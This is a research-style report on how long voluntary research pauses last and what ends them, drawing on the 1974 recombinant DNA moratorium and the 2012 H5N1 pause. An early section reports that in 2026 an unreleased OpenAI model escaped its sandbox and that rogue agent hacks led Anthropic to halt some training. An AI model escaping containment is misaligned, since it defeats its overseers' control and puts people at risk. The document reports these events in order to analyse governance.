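# How long voluntary research pauses last and what ends them

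## What counts as a voluntary research pause, and how is its length measured?

A voluntary research pause is a temporary stop to a defined kind of research that researchers accept without being legally required to. Scientists, companies and governments have all tried it. Molecular biologists held off on some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) in 1974, influenza researchers stopped making bird flu more transmissible in 2012, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), halted parts of their model training in 2026. Pauses usually begin when a risk is poorly understood and the field is growing too fast for one laboratory's restraint to make much difference. They may end because competitors stop complying, because new evidence changes the estimate of the risk, or because the people who agreed to the pause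 are no longer in charge. To tell these causes apart, we need a set of cases counted in the same way, but the usual term in the literature, "moratorium", also covers several other things.

### How a pause differs from its neighbours

Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. When it ends, the activity may resume freely, resume under controls, or be banned permanently. *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021), a paper on changes to human DNA that descendants would inherit, adds that the activity must otherwise be lawful and argues that an open-ended moratorium is a contradiction in terms. Herzog and Parson also require some limit, but it need not be written down. They count a stop as a moratorium if at least some of its proponents clearly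 meant it to be conditional or limited in time. This looser test suits the history better, because participants have often left the end vague.

The name given to a stop is a poor guide to whether it counts as a pause. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* describes scientists who resist the word "moratorium" while admitting that self-regulation already amounts to an "effective moratorium". In 1999 twelve European Union states announced that they would suspend approvals of genetically modified crops, and the next approval under the revised rules came only in 2004, yet the EU's official position is that no moratorium ever existed. Bans are also sometimes called moratoria. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written in 1997 for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Cook-Deegan called some supposed moratoria "a ban I don't want to call a ban". Supporters of the US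 Congress's limits on federal money for embryo and fetal research wanted them to be permanent, and the limits looked temporary only because spending laws expire.

Those limits also applied only to funding, and a funding pause works differently from a voluntary one. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes both kinds in bird flu research. In January 2012, 39 researchers agreed to stop certain experiments for 60 days. In October 2014, the US government stopped paying for experiments likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, until it had adopted a new policy. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The scientists on those grants had no say, while anyone with private money could continue. Cook-Deegan describes how, when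 federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation stopped, private centres did the work instead and the government lost its most direct means of influencing it. A funding pause can therefore last for decades while the research continues.

A legal ban binds everyone in a country, whoever funds the research, and is harder to undo. Cook-Deegan compares Germany, which made inherited genetic changes in humans a crime, with the US, where an advisory committee announced that it would "not at present entertain" proposals for them. The committee could reverse its position with another announcement, whereas Germany's parliament would have had to amend a statute. SRM360, an information source on solar geoengineering, says a ban aims to stop something indefinitely, while a moratorium aims to gain time to learn about the risks or to bargain. A government's pause counts as voluntary when it suspends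 the government's own activities, such as weapons tests, but not when it orders private laboratories to close. *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (Cleobury, 2024) uses "moratorium" to mean a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities.

An agreement not to publish restricts what researchers tell others but lets their experiments continue. In late 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel without legal power over journals, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* remove some details from two bird flu papers before publication. The panel reversed its recommendation in March 2012, but the researchers' pause on the experiments continued, so the two restraints need separate dates.

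A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which an AI developer promises to strengthen safeguards or stop. Adopting a threshold does not itself stop any work. Researchers can measure how long the promise remains unchanged, but a pause begins only if a model reaches the threshold and the developer then stops.

### What to record about each case

Herzog and Parson treat scope, actors and termination conditions as the basic features of any moratorium. Scope comes first, because without it nobody can tell whether an experiment broke the pause. The 2012 bird flu statement covered research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and experiments with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. Other influenza research continued. Herzog and Parson point out that a pause meant to manage risk must allow the studies that would measure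 that risk.

In AI, the scope of a pause usually follows the stages of training. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers start with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Later they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. A company can stop one stage and continue the other. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic then temporarily halted some RL. In November, Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO delays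 model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic's two stops count as separate pauses, each with its own dates, because they cover different work.

Herzog and Parson write that a pause's announced end can be set by a fixed duration, an outside condition or a decision rule, such as a majority vote at an annual meeting, and that these can combine. Anthropic's pretraining delay combines two of them: it lasts at least six weeks, and longer if the safety work is unfinished in January, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). Some end conditions cannot be met in practice. US regulations once barred federal funding of research on in vitro fertilisation unless an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. The board closed in 1980 when its budget went to another commission, which left no body that could give permission. Cook-Deegan adds that a later health secretary,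 Otis Bowen, intended to charter a new board but left office just before signing.

Peers, journals, funders or the law may enforce a pause. Herzog and Parson observe that a group that binds itself often has only moral pressure to keep members in line, while an outside authority may also control money or make binding rules. Moral pressure can still badly damage a career. Martin Cline, who had put recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy, lost a department chairmanship and several grants, and Cook-Deegan judges that the main penalty was the damage to Cline's reputation. Kaan and colleagues note that enforcement can also come from fertility clinics, which can refuse a service, and from leading medical journals, whose ethical requirements hundreds of other journals have copied. The weakness of all these controls, they write, is that researchers can move to a country with looser oversight.

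The last entry is the way the pause ended, and there are four possibilities.

- **Replacement by rules:** the pause gives way to standing conditions under which the work may go on.
- **End condition judged met:** those holding back decide that the required state of affairs has arrived, or the announced term runs out, and they resume without new standing rules.
- **Defection:** a participant resumes, and keeps going, while others still hold back.
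- **Lapse:** those who made the promise drop or rewrite it although its end condition remains unmet.

If the end condition was a set of new rules, the case counts as replacement. Whether an end condition has been met is a matter of judgment, because a voluntary pause seldom has a referee. Herzog and Parson note that termination conditions may be no more than shared expectations, which whoever is in charge at the time will interpret. A single breach that colleagues condemn and that does not continue counts as a violation but does not end the pause. If a law takes over from the promise, the work has still not resumed, so only the entry for enforcement changes.

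### One pause, several lengths

Suppose ten laboratories agree to stop a certain kind of experiment for 60 days, but none resumes when the 60 days end. Two resume on day 90, seven more on day 300, and the last, in a country whose government is slow to issue safety rules, on day 400.

| Event | Day | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Announced term runs out | 60 | How long the laboratories promised to stop |
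| First laboratories resume | 90 | How long all of them held back |
| Most laboratories resume | 300 | How long most of the work stood still |
| Last laboratory resumes | 400 | How long the most patient, or most constrained, participant waited |

A pause's length can also be averaged across laboratories. For two laboratories that pause for 90 days, seven for 300 and one for 400, the total is 2,680 laboratory-days and the average is 268 days, although no laboratory's pause ends on day 268.

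The length of a pause is the time from the day it takes effect to the day a participant first openly resumes work within its scope, or the day the participants jointly declare it over, whichever comes first. If one laboratory openly resumes on day 90 while eight others hold back, the pause is counted as 90 days in the comparisons that follow. Whether the other eight can keep holding back while rivals work is a question about competition. The date of a first resumption can also be looked up, whereas finding the date when most laboratories had resumed would require a census that rarely exists. If a company pauses alone, the pause ends when the company restarts. Outsiders who never joined cannot end a pause by continuing their work, although they may tempt a participant to resume.

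This rule makes a pause look fragile when one minor laboratory leaves early and everyone else keeps pausing for another seven months, so the announced term and the date of general resumption should appear beside the main figure wherever the sources give them. In the invented case, the entry would read: announced for 60 days, held for 90, general resumption on day 300, ended by defection.

### Pauses that have not ended

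Some pauses are still running. All that anyone can know about such an ongoing case is a minimum. Medical statisticians meet the same difficulty with patients who are alive when a study closes, and they call it right censoring. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, explain the standard remedy, the Kaplan-Meier method, which keeps each unfinished case in the count for as long as observers have followed it. At every ending one takes the number of cases still running just before it, *n*, and the number that end then, *d*. The estimated share of pauses that outlast time *t* is the product of all the fractions up to that time:

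S(t) = product of (n − d) / n

Suppose that three of five hypothetical pauses ended, after 2, 6 and 12 months, and the other two are still in force after 24 and 60 months. The median length of the finished pauses alone is 6 months. When the ongoing pauses are included, the estimated share still in force is 4/5 = 0.8 after month 2, 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 after month 6, and 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 after month 12. The median is therefore 12 months, when the share first falls below one half. The mean can't be calculated because two of the lengths are unknown, and *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* (Dudley, Wickham and Coombs, 2016) gives this as one reason for reporting medians. Adding a sixth pause that began only a month ago would not change these estimates, because it has not yet lasted as long as the shortest finished pause. Anthropic's pretraining delay, a few weeks old in early December 2026, is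 in roughly that position.

Research pauses do not fit the method well enough to produce a reliable curve. The method assumes that cases entering early and late face the same prospects, and there is little reason to think this is true of academic biologists in 1974 and rival companies in 2026. Dudley and colleagues also warn that very small samples are prone to error, and they repeat a recommendation to stop estimating once fewer than ten subjects in a small study remain under observation. A list of a dozen pauses would fall below ten after three endings. It is safer to write "at least" before the length of each ongoing pause and leave it out of any average of finished ones.

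The end date of a pause can also be uncertain. If a laboratory resumes research in secret and an inspection later reveals it, the pause ended sometime between the last day observers knew it was still in effect and the day of discovery. D'Arrigo and colleagues call this interval censoring, and the end date should be recorded as a range.

### The cases that nobody remembers

The list of known pauses would not be a fair sample even if every date were exact. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes re-examined three well-regarded studies in comparative politics that had selected their cases by outcome. Each time, she reached a different conclusion when she used cases chosen without regard to outcome. The same bias could affect a study of research pauses. If eminent scientists backed all the pauses that people remember, eminence will seem to make a pause work, unless somebody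 also counts the eminent scientists whose calls for a pause went unanswered.

Such a gap can arise for sensible reasons. Herzog and Parson found eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale modification of the climate. For their historical comparison, they chose twelve moratoria from other fields, all of which had come into force, attracted significant debate and left an adequate literature. Their sample can be used to study how moratoria behave once they exist, but not to estimate how often calls for one succeed.

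People may also misremember in the other direction, by underestimating how common restraint has been. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that they do, because dangerous new weapons and failed arms control stay vivid while technologies that nobody built end up as footnotes. Its examples include the majority of some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began and later abandoned. Many of those were cancellations, or projects that looked too costly, and would not qualify as voluntary research pauses. The argument still applies to pauses that worked and left little trace.

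These two distortions affect different estimates, so they do not cancel out. Forgetting proposals that led to no pause makes calls for a pause seem more likely to succeed than they are. Pauses that did take hold can also be forgotten, and if those were long, the typical pause may look shorter than it was.

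## Why did the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA end within a year?

The pause on recombinant DNA research began with a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974 and ended at a conference seven months later. Historians know of no laboratory that broke it, and scientists learned little in those months about how dangerous the experiments were. The pause ended because the conference participants agreed on a way to sort experiments by risk and decided that most could go ahead with precautions matched to that risk.

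### What scientists feared

Researchers in the early 1970s usually made recombinant DNA using plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry and copy separately from their main chromosome. An enzyme cuts the ring open and cuts out a piece of foreign DNA. If the enzyme leaves "sticky" ends, the foreign piece attaches to the open ring, and another enzyme seals the join. The researcher then puts the ring back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA each time it divides. Biologists call this cloning a gene. In 1972, Janet Mertz and Ronald Davis at Stanford University made the method much easier when they found that a common enzyme, EcoRI, leaves sticky ends (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

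Most of these experiments used strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Other strains live in the human gut and exchange DNA with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Biologists worried that an altered strain might escape and spread resistance to antibiotics, make a toxin or carry cancer-causing genes into people. Most laboratories used a weakened strain called K-12, which probably could not survive outside the lab but might pass its plasmids to hardier strains before it died.

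Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already stopped one such project. Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a dish cancerous, into *E. coli*, but the group gave up the experiment after Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory objected in 1971. Yi argues that this restraint gave an opening to Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who worked with non-viral DNA. In 1973 they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, cloned frog DNA in bacteria. Berg heard about it only afterwards and was upset at losing the lead. Other scientists then began asking for plasmids, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

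### What the letter asked scientists to stop

Boyer described the new method at a private scientific meeting in June 1973. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences about the risks. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee in April 1974. Eleven scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, signed the letter that followed, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment.

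Type 1 covered new plasmids that might give a strain of bacteria an antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that it did not already have. It also covered new plasmids that combined resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with that combination already existed in nature. Type 2 covered joining DNA from any animal virus, cancer-causing or not, to plasmids or to other viral DNA that could copy itself.

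The signatories advised only caution for a third kind of work, joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids or viruses. They wrote that such experiments "should not be undertaken lightly", because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. This was a much larger group of experiments, and Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that the committee disagreed about how risky they were. The group included the cloning of frog genes and, later, of the gene for insulin, so the pause left the most profitable part of the field formally open.

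The signatories set a condition for ending the pause, whereas the bird flu researchers in 2012 announced a number of days. They gave two versions of that condition. Near the start of the letter, the pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. In the last paragraph, they required only "attempts" at evaluation and "some resolution" of the open questions. A conference could meet the second version without new laboratory evidence. The signatories also asked for an international meeting early in 1975 and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

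### From the letter to the guidelines

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, including 51 from institutions outside the US and 21 from the news media. Participants at first argued over which experiments were dangerous. According to Peterson, some were reluctant to call anything hazardous in case the pause became a permanent ban, while others expected governments to impose a ban if scientists looked careless.

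Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting safety rules to match. Participants no longer had to choose between stopping everything and allowing everything. Sydney Brenner, a biologist at the British Medical Research Council, proposed breeding bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, gave participants another reason to accept rules by explaining how courts could hold scientists liable for injuries.

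On the last day the participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by a show of hands. The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), set out four levels of containment. The lowest required researchers to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, and the highest required them to work behind air locks and shower on the way out. Work with animal viruses, which the letter had asked everyone to defer, could now proceed at the third level with weakened bacteria. The participants still deferred experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, with toxin genes, and with cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

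New evidence cannot explain why the pause ended in February 1975. The scientists who ended it at the Asilomar conference did not claim that the risk had turned out to be small. Their summary statement calls the hazards "extremely difficult" to evaluate and gives the participants' own ignorance as the reason for caution. A change of leadership cannot explain it either, because Paul Berg chaired both the committee that called for the pause and the one that organised the conference.

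NIH took another sixteen months to write detailed guidelines. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee produced a draft in 1975 that many scientists, including Berg, thought was weaker than the Asilomar recommendations. Forty-eight biologists signed a joint protest, and the committee tightened the draft in December. NIH released the guidelines on 23 June 1976, effective that day, and described them as stricter than the Asilomar statement (NIH 1976).

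The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three grades of weakened bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that bacteria of the middle grade had to be weak enough that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

The length of the pause depends on which of these events counts as its end.

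| Possible end | Date | Days since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar participants vote to let most work proceed | 27 February 1975 | 216 |
| National Academy of Sciences approves the final statement | 20 May 1975 | 298 |
| NIH guidelines take effect | 23 June 1976 | 698 |

The pause lasted 216 days and ended when the scientists observing it voted at Asilomar to replace it with rules. It is less clear when experiments generally resumed. Cook-Deegan writes that the new NIH committee adopted the Asilomar draft as interim rules for federally funded research on the day the conference ended. Peterson, however, dates the resumption to mid-1976 and describes scientists as still observing the moratorium while NIH worked on the guidelines. Both may be partly right. Many experiments required weakened bacteria that were still being developed in February 1975, so a researcher could have permission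 in principle but no suitable bacteria to work with.

Scientists grew impatient waiting for the guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director in July 1975, later recalled a warning that they were "close to mutiny". If the pause had been meant to last until the guidelines were finished, scientists might have broken it.

### Why laboratories complied

Cook-Deegan found no known violation of the voluntary phase, and the National Library of Medicine describes the pause as "universally observed". Compliance was easier than usual because few laboratories had mastered the technique, and people who had developed its main tools had signed the letter. Peterson recounts that a company selling the cutting enzymes enclosed a notice with one shipment, saying it supplied them on the understanding that nobody would use them for the deferred experiments.

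LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee, notes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that federal agencies paid for most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, so anyone who ignored the later guidelines risked losing a grant. In Britain, the Medical Research Council essentially banned the experiments named in the letter during the pause. A smallpox leak from a laboratory had killed two people in Britain in 1973, and the public had little tolerance for risk.

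Journals helped mainly by spreading the request. The letter appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which the relevant scientists read and wanted to publish in. Editors applied no formal pressure until 1976, when Fredrickson asked journals to have authors describe their safety precautions.

The planned meeting probably mattered most, because it made waiting easier. Scientists who paused their experiments in the autumn of 1974 knew that colleagues would reconsider the pause within months, and they could do other experiments in the meantime. Cook-Deegan compares them to racing drivers who hold their positions for a few laps behind a caution flag, and doubts that the drivers would have accepted a permanent limit on their engines.

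Funding cannot fully explain why researchers followed the first guidelines. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the guidelines bound only research supported by NIH, although other federal agencies later adopted them. Cook-Deegan found that privately funded researchers generally followed them too, partly because scientists understood that a scandal could lead to the whole field losing its freedom.

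The best-known breach came two years after the pause ended, but it shows how easily a breach during the pause could have gone unnoticed. In January 1977 the NIH committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, as a carrier for foreign genes, but the rules also required the NIH director to certify it. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, heard about the approval by telephone and used the plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene. On 4 February the laboratory learned that the certificate had not arrived. The team kept examining its clones until at least 3 March, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. In May the university announced the cloning of the gene, supposedly with a different plasmid that NIH had certified in April.

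William Rutter, the head of the department, had told NIH's deputy director informally, and later testified that they had handled the conversation so that it would not require formal disclosure. The NIH office responsible for the guidelines found out from a *Science* reporter on 9 September. In a 1995 patent case, a federal judge found that the team had knowingly broken the rules and had published data that really came from the uncertified plasmid. The university appealed, and several of the facts were still in dispute when Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997. The plasmid turned out to be safe, and NIH certified it in July 1977.

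The responsible office therefore took seven months to learn about a breach in one of the world's best-known laboratories, even though written rules required researchers to report problems. The voluntary pause lasted about seven months and had no such rules. The lack of known violations is good evidence that nobody openly broke the pause, but weaker evidence that nobody tried a forbidden experiment. Rivals did some informal policing. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were questioning how the California group had worked so fast, when a Harvard group doing similar experiments was taking considerably longer.

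Another accusation from that period involved Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who openly called the dangers imaginary and had no formal safety agreement on file at NIH. Investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the rules, but NIH held up its recombinant DNA grants for five months during the investigation.

### A second pause in Cambridge

In July 1976, two weeks after NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own pause on experiments that needed the two highest levels of physical containment. It then appointed a review board made up mostly of local citizens with no background in the field. The council lifted the moratorium in February 1977, after about seven months, and adopted an ordinance that added containment requirements and health monitoring to the NIH rules.

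The Cambridge halt is a separate case because a local government imposed it over the objections of many scientists, whereas scientists chose the 1974 pause themselves. Both ended when rules replaced them. In Cambridge, the citizens' board reached that result after hearing evidence from both sides, which suggests that graded safety rules could also satisfy people who had no experiments waiting.

### Why NIH later loosened the rules

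NIH began relaxing its strict 1976 guidelines in late 1978 and went much further in the early 1980s. By about 1982, according to Walters, it had left what little oversight remained to local institutions. This loosening had different causes from the end of the pause, though the two are sometimes confused. By the time NIH relaxed the guidelines, scientists had evidence about the risk.

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess whether K-12, the E. coli strain used in recombinant DNA experiments, could become dangerous. They reviewed studies in which volunteers had swallowed K-12 and it had soon died out in the gut. They also discussed failed attempts to make it cause disease by giving it harmful genes from other bacteria. The group concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not make K-12 capable of causing an epidemic, but they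 were less certain about whether it might pass DNA to hardier strains.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested the fear about viruses. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily, causes tumours in some rodents and leaves antibodies that a blood test can detect. They and their colleagues cloned its DNA in K-12 inside a high-containment laboratory, then fed or injected mice with the bacteria and with the recombinant DNA. The live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some injected preparations containing two joined copies did, but far less readily than the virus itself. The results were reassuring about the accident that had worried Pollack in 1971, but critics could reply that the two-copy preparations were still a new route of infection, and that one virus in one weakened strain could not represent every experiment.

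Other findings supported the same conclusion. Cook-Deegan mentions evidence that bacteria already exchange genes in nature. Yi points to the discovery that animal genes contain introns, stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot process. Most natural animal genes would therefore not work properly in *E. coli*.

Commercial interest was growing over the same years, and Yi shows that it was already present during the pause. Cohen described the cloning method to Stanford's licensing office in June 1974, a month before the letter appeared. The university applied for a patent in November, while Cohen and Boyer were both publicly asking others to hold back. Boyer founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976. The firm raced UCSF and a Harvard group to clone the human insulin gene, and a writer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory observed that "it seemed almost chic not to know the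 NIH rules".

The dates limit how much commercial interest can explain the end of the pause. Genentech was founded fourteen months after Asilomar, and most participants there knew nothing about the patent application. Once the NIH guidelines were in force, Genentech worked within them. Cloning natural human DNA required a P4 laboratory, so the firm paid chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. It produced insulin in bacteria in September 1978, before NIH had loosened the guidelines much.

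Yi nevertheless argues that the drive for deregulation and private ownership contributed to the later relaxation, and this is plausible. Cohen campaigned against legislation on recombinant DNA while advising another biotechnology firm, Cetus, and the prospect of cheap insulin made delay harder to justify. Safety evidence and commercial hopes arrived together, so timing alone can't separate their effects. Commercial pressure may explain some of the speed, but the risk studies seem to better explain why the rules were relaxed, since even scientists who had pressed for caution changed their minds. By early 1979 Singer was complaining that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly, and soon afterwards some of the Asilomar organisers wanted to make them voluntary.

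### Did scientists ask too narrow a question?

Critics of Asilomar object that scientists discussed how to do the research safely and avoided asking whether they should do it at all. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by setting aside human genetic engineering and the technique's use in weapons. The organisers mostly invited people who were doing such research, were planning it or were experts in its hazards. Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, offered to speak about eugenics and who should control the direction of research, but the organisers did not invite him. Mertz, whose abandoned experiment had started the argument, said in 1977 that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery benefited it.

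Defenders answer that the meeting could reach agreement only because its agenda was narrow. According to Peterson, the organisers feared that a wider debate would delay safety rules and leave the decision to politicians under pressure to impose sweeping bans. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) goes further and credits the scientists with unprecedented openness to other disciplines, the press and the public. NIH widened the discussion afterwards. Fredrickson brought ethicists, students and a judge into the review of the guidelines, and NIH later reserved a third of the seats on its advisory committee for non-scientists.

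This is a fair defence of the scientists' motives. People who only wanted to get back to work would hardly have protested, as Berg and others did in 1975, that the draft rules were too weak. But anyone who offers this defence also concedes the critics' main point, that the agenda was limited to safety, which helps to explain why the pause was so short. Specialists could settle questions about air locks and weakened bacteria in a few days. If the pause could have ended only with public agreement on whether anyone should engineer living things, it would have had to last longer than laboratories would probably have tolerated, since they were already close to defying it after waiting for safety rules alone.

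## Why did a 60-day pause on bird flu experiments last a year?

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments to make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals. They ended it on 23 January 2013, after 369 days. Within the first month, they had agreed to wait for governments to settle the safety conditions for such work, which took far longer than 60 days. The US government has since stopped funding similar experiments twice, from 2014 to 2017 and again from 2025, and both times researchers have had to wait for officials to write new rules.

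### Why the ferret experiments caused alarm

H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Epstein explains that they had probably caught it from birds and that the virus did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's laboratory at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison looked for genetic changes that might let the virus spread among mammals. Health agencies could then watch for those changes in wild viruses, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. By late 2011 both laboratories had made viruses that travelled through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how influenza spreads among people.

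Critics worried that such a virus might escape, or that somebody might use the published details to make a weapon. Nobody knew whether the viruses would also spread among people, and the researchers pointed out that nobody could test this, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Fouchier had added to the alarm by calling his own virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*).

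### How 60 days became a year

Fouchier, Kawaoka and Paul Keim promoted the idea of a pause. Keim chaired the US biosecurity board that had asked the journals to cut details from the two papers. They modelled the pause partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. The signatories wanted time to explain the benefits of their research and the precautions they took, and to let governments and other organisations review their policies. They did not say how anyone would know when these aims had been met. Some experts doubted that 60 days would be enough. Adolfo García-Sastre of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, who had helped to start the pause, hoped it would be "ample time" (AFP, *Bird flu researchers agree to 60-day halt*, 2012).

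The 60 days would have run out on 20 March. On 16 and 17 February, less than halfway through, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting about the two studies recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had fully clarified the safety and security conditions for further work. They called this urgent but set no new date, and the researchers agreed to comply, according to Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*. The end of the pause now depended on governments.

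The argument about publication ended much sooner. The biosecurity board reversed its advice in March, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Governments reached different decisions at different speeds. In January 2012, Canada's public health agency decided that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people belonged in level 4 laboratories, the most secure kind. In March, a Dutch advisory commission told its government that the precautions in Fouchier's original permit, an enhanced form of level 3, were still adequate. As of October, US advisers had not published their recommendations.

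By then the leaders of the pause wanted to end it. On 9 October 2012, Fouchier and colleagues argued that some countries had met the conditions and that it was "unreasonable to extend the pause" until every country had decided. The wider group waited another 106 days before ending it. In December, NIH, which had funded both ferret studies, held a workshop on its draft rules for funding such work. Epstein reports that researchers cited the workshop as one reason to end the pause.

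All 39 original signatories and one more scientist signed the letter that ended the pause, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013). They wrote that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They argued that the benefits of studying H5N1 outweighed the risks because the virus was still evolving in nature and might become able to spread among mammals without any laboratory work. Researchers with their government's approval, they wrote, had "a public-health responsibility to resume this important work". They said that researchers in countries that had not yet decided should continue to wait, as should anyone using US money, wherever they worked.

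### One pause with several endings

The letter therefore ended the joint pause, but research did not restart everywhere. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that the researchers listed the Netherlands, China and, in principle, the other European Union countries as ready. Canada would allow the work in level 4 laboratories, while Japan and the US were still reviewing their policies. Fouchier expected to restart part of his research within weeks, but his NIH-funded experiments had to wait. Kawaoka, who also signed the letter, could not restart at all until US agencies finished their guidelines.

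The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its funding rules on 21 February 2013, 29 days after the letter. Officials above the funding agency now had to review any proposed experiment likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. They could approve it only if it met seven criteria, including that natural evolution could produce the virus and that no safer method could answer the same question. Epstein calls the first of these two the "No Blue Sky" principle. Preparing for a virus that would never arise in nature brings little benefit, and the only real danger comes from the laboratory that makes it.

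The pause lasted 369 days, and it counts as having ended because its participants judged the end condition met. In the US it is closer to a pause replaced by rules, because new rules followed, but the Dutch advisers had only endorsed the precautions already in Fouchier's permit. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* gives the length as "more than 8 months", which fits the time up to October, when three researchers appealed for the pause to end. The pause continued after that.

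### A funding pause that lasted three years

The next stop followed a series of accidents. In 2014 leading US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1. The accidents showed that even the best-equipped laboratories made serious mistakes, though none involved a deliberately enhanced virus.

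One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until there was a quantitative and objective assessment of the risks and benefits. Another group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do such work safely, and that its risks and benefits were hard to assess accurately because research often produces unexpected results.

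On 17 October 2014 the White House announced its funding pause on experiments that could make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more dangerous. These were called gain-of-function experiments, although biologists use the term more broadly, for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. The pause applied to every federal agency, even though only HHS had funded the ferret studies, so researchers could not turn to another agency for funding. By NIH's count it stopped 21 projects, and exemptions later allowed ten of them to continue.

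The White House specified no number of days. The new policy had to follow a "robust and broad deliberative process," which included two public symposia at the National Academies, in December 2014 and March 2016, and a risk-benefit analysis by a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, in April 2016. The biosecurity board gave its recommendations in May 2016. The White House turned them into guidance for departments in January 2017, and in December HHS turned that guidance into a framework for its own grants.

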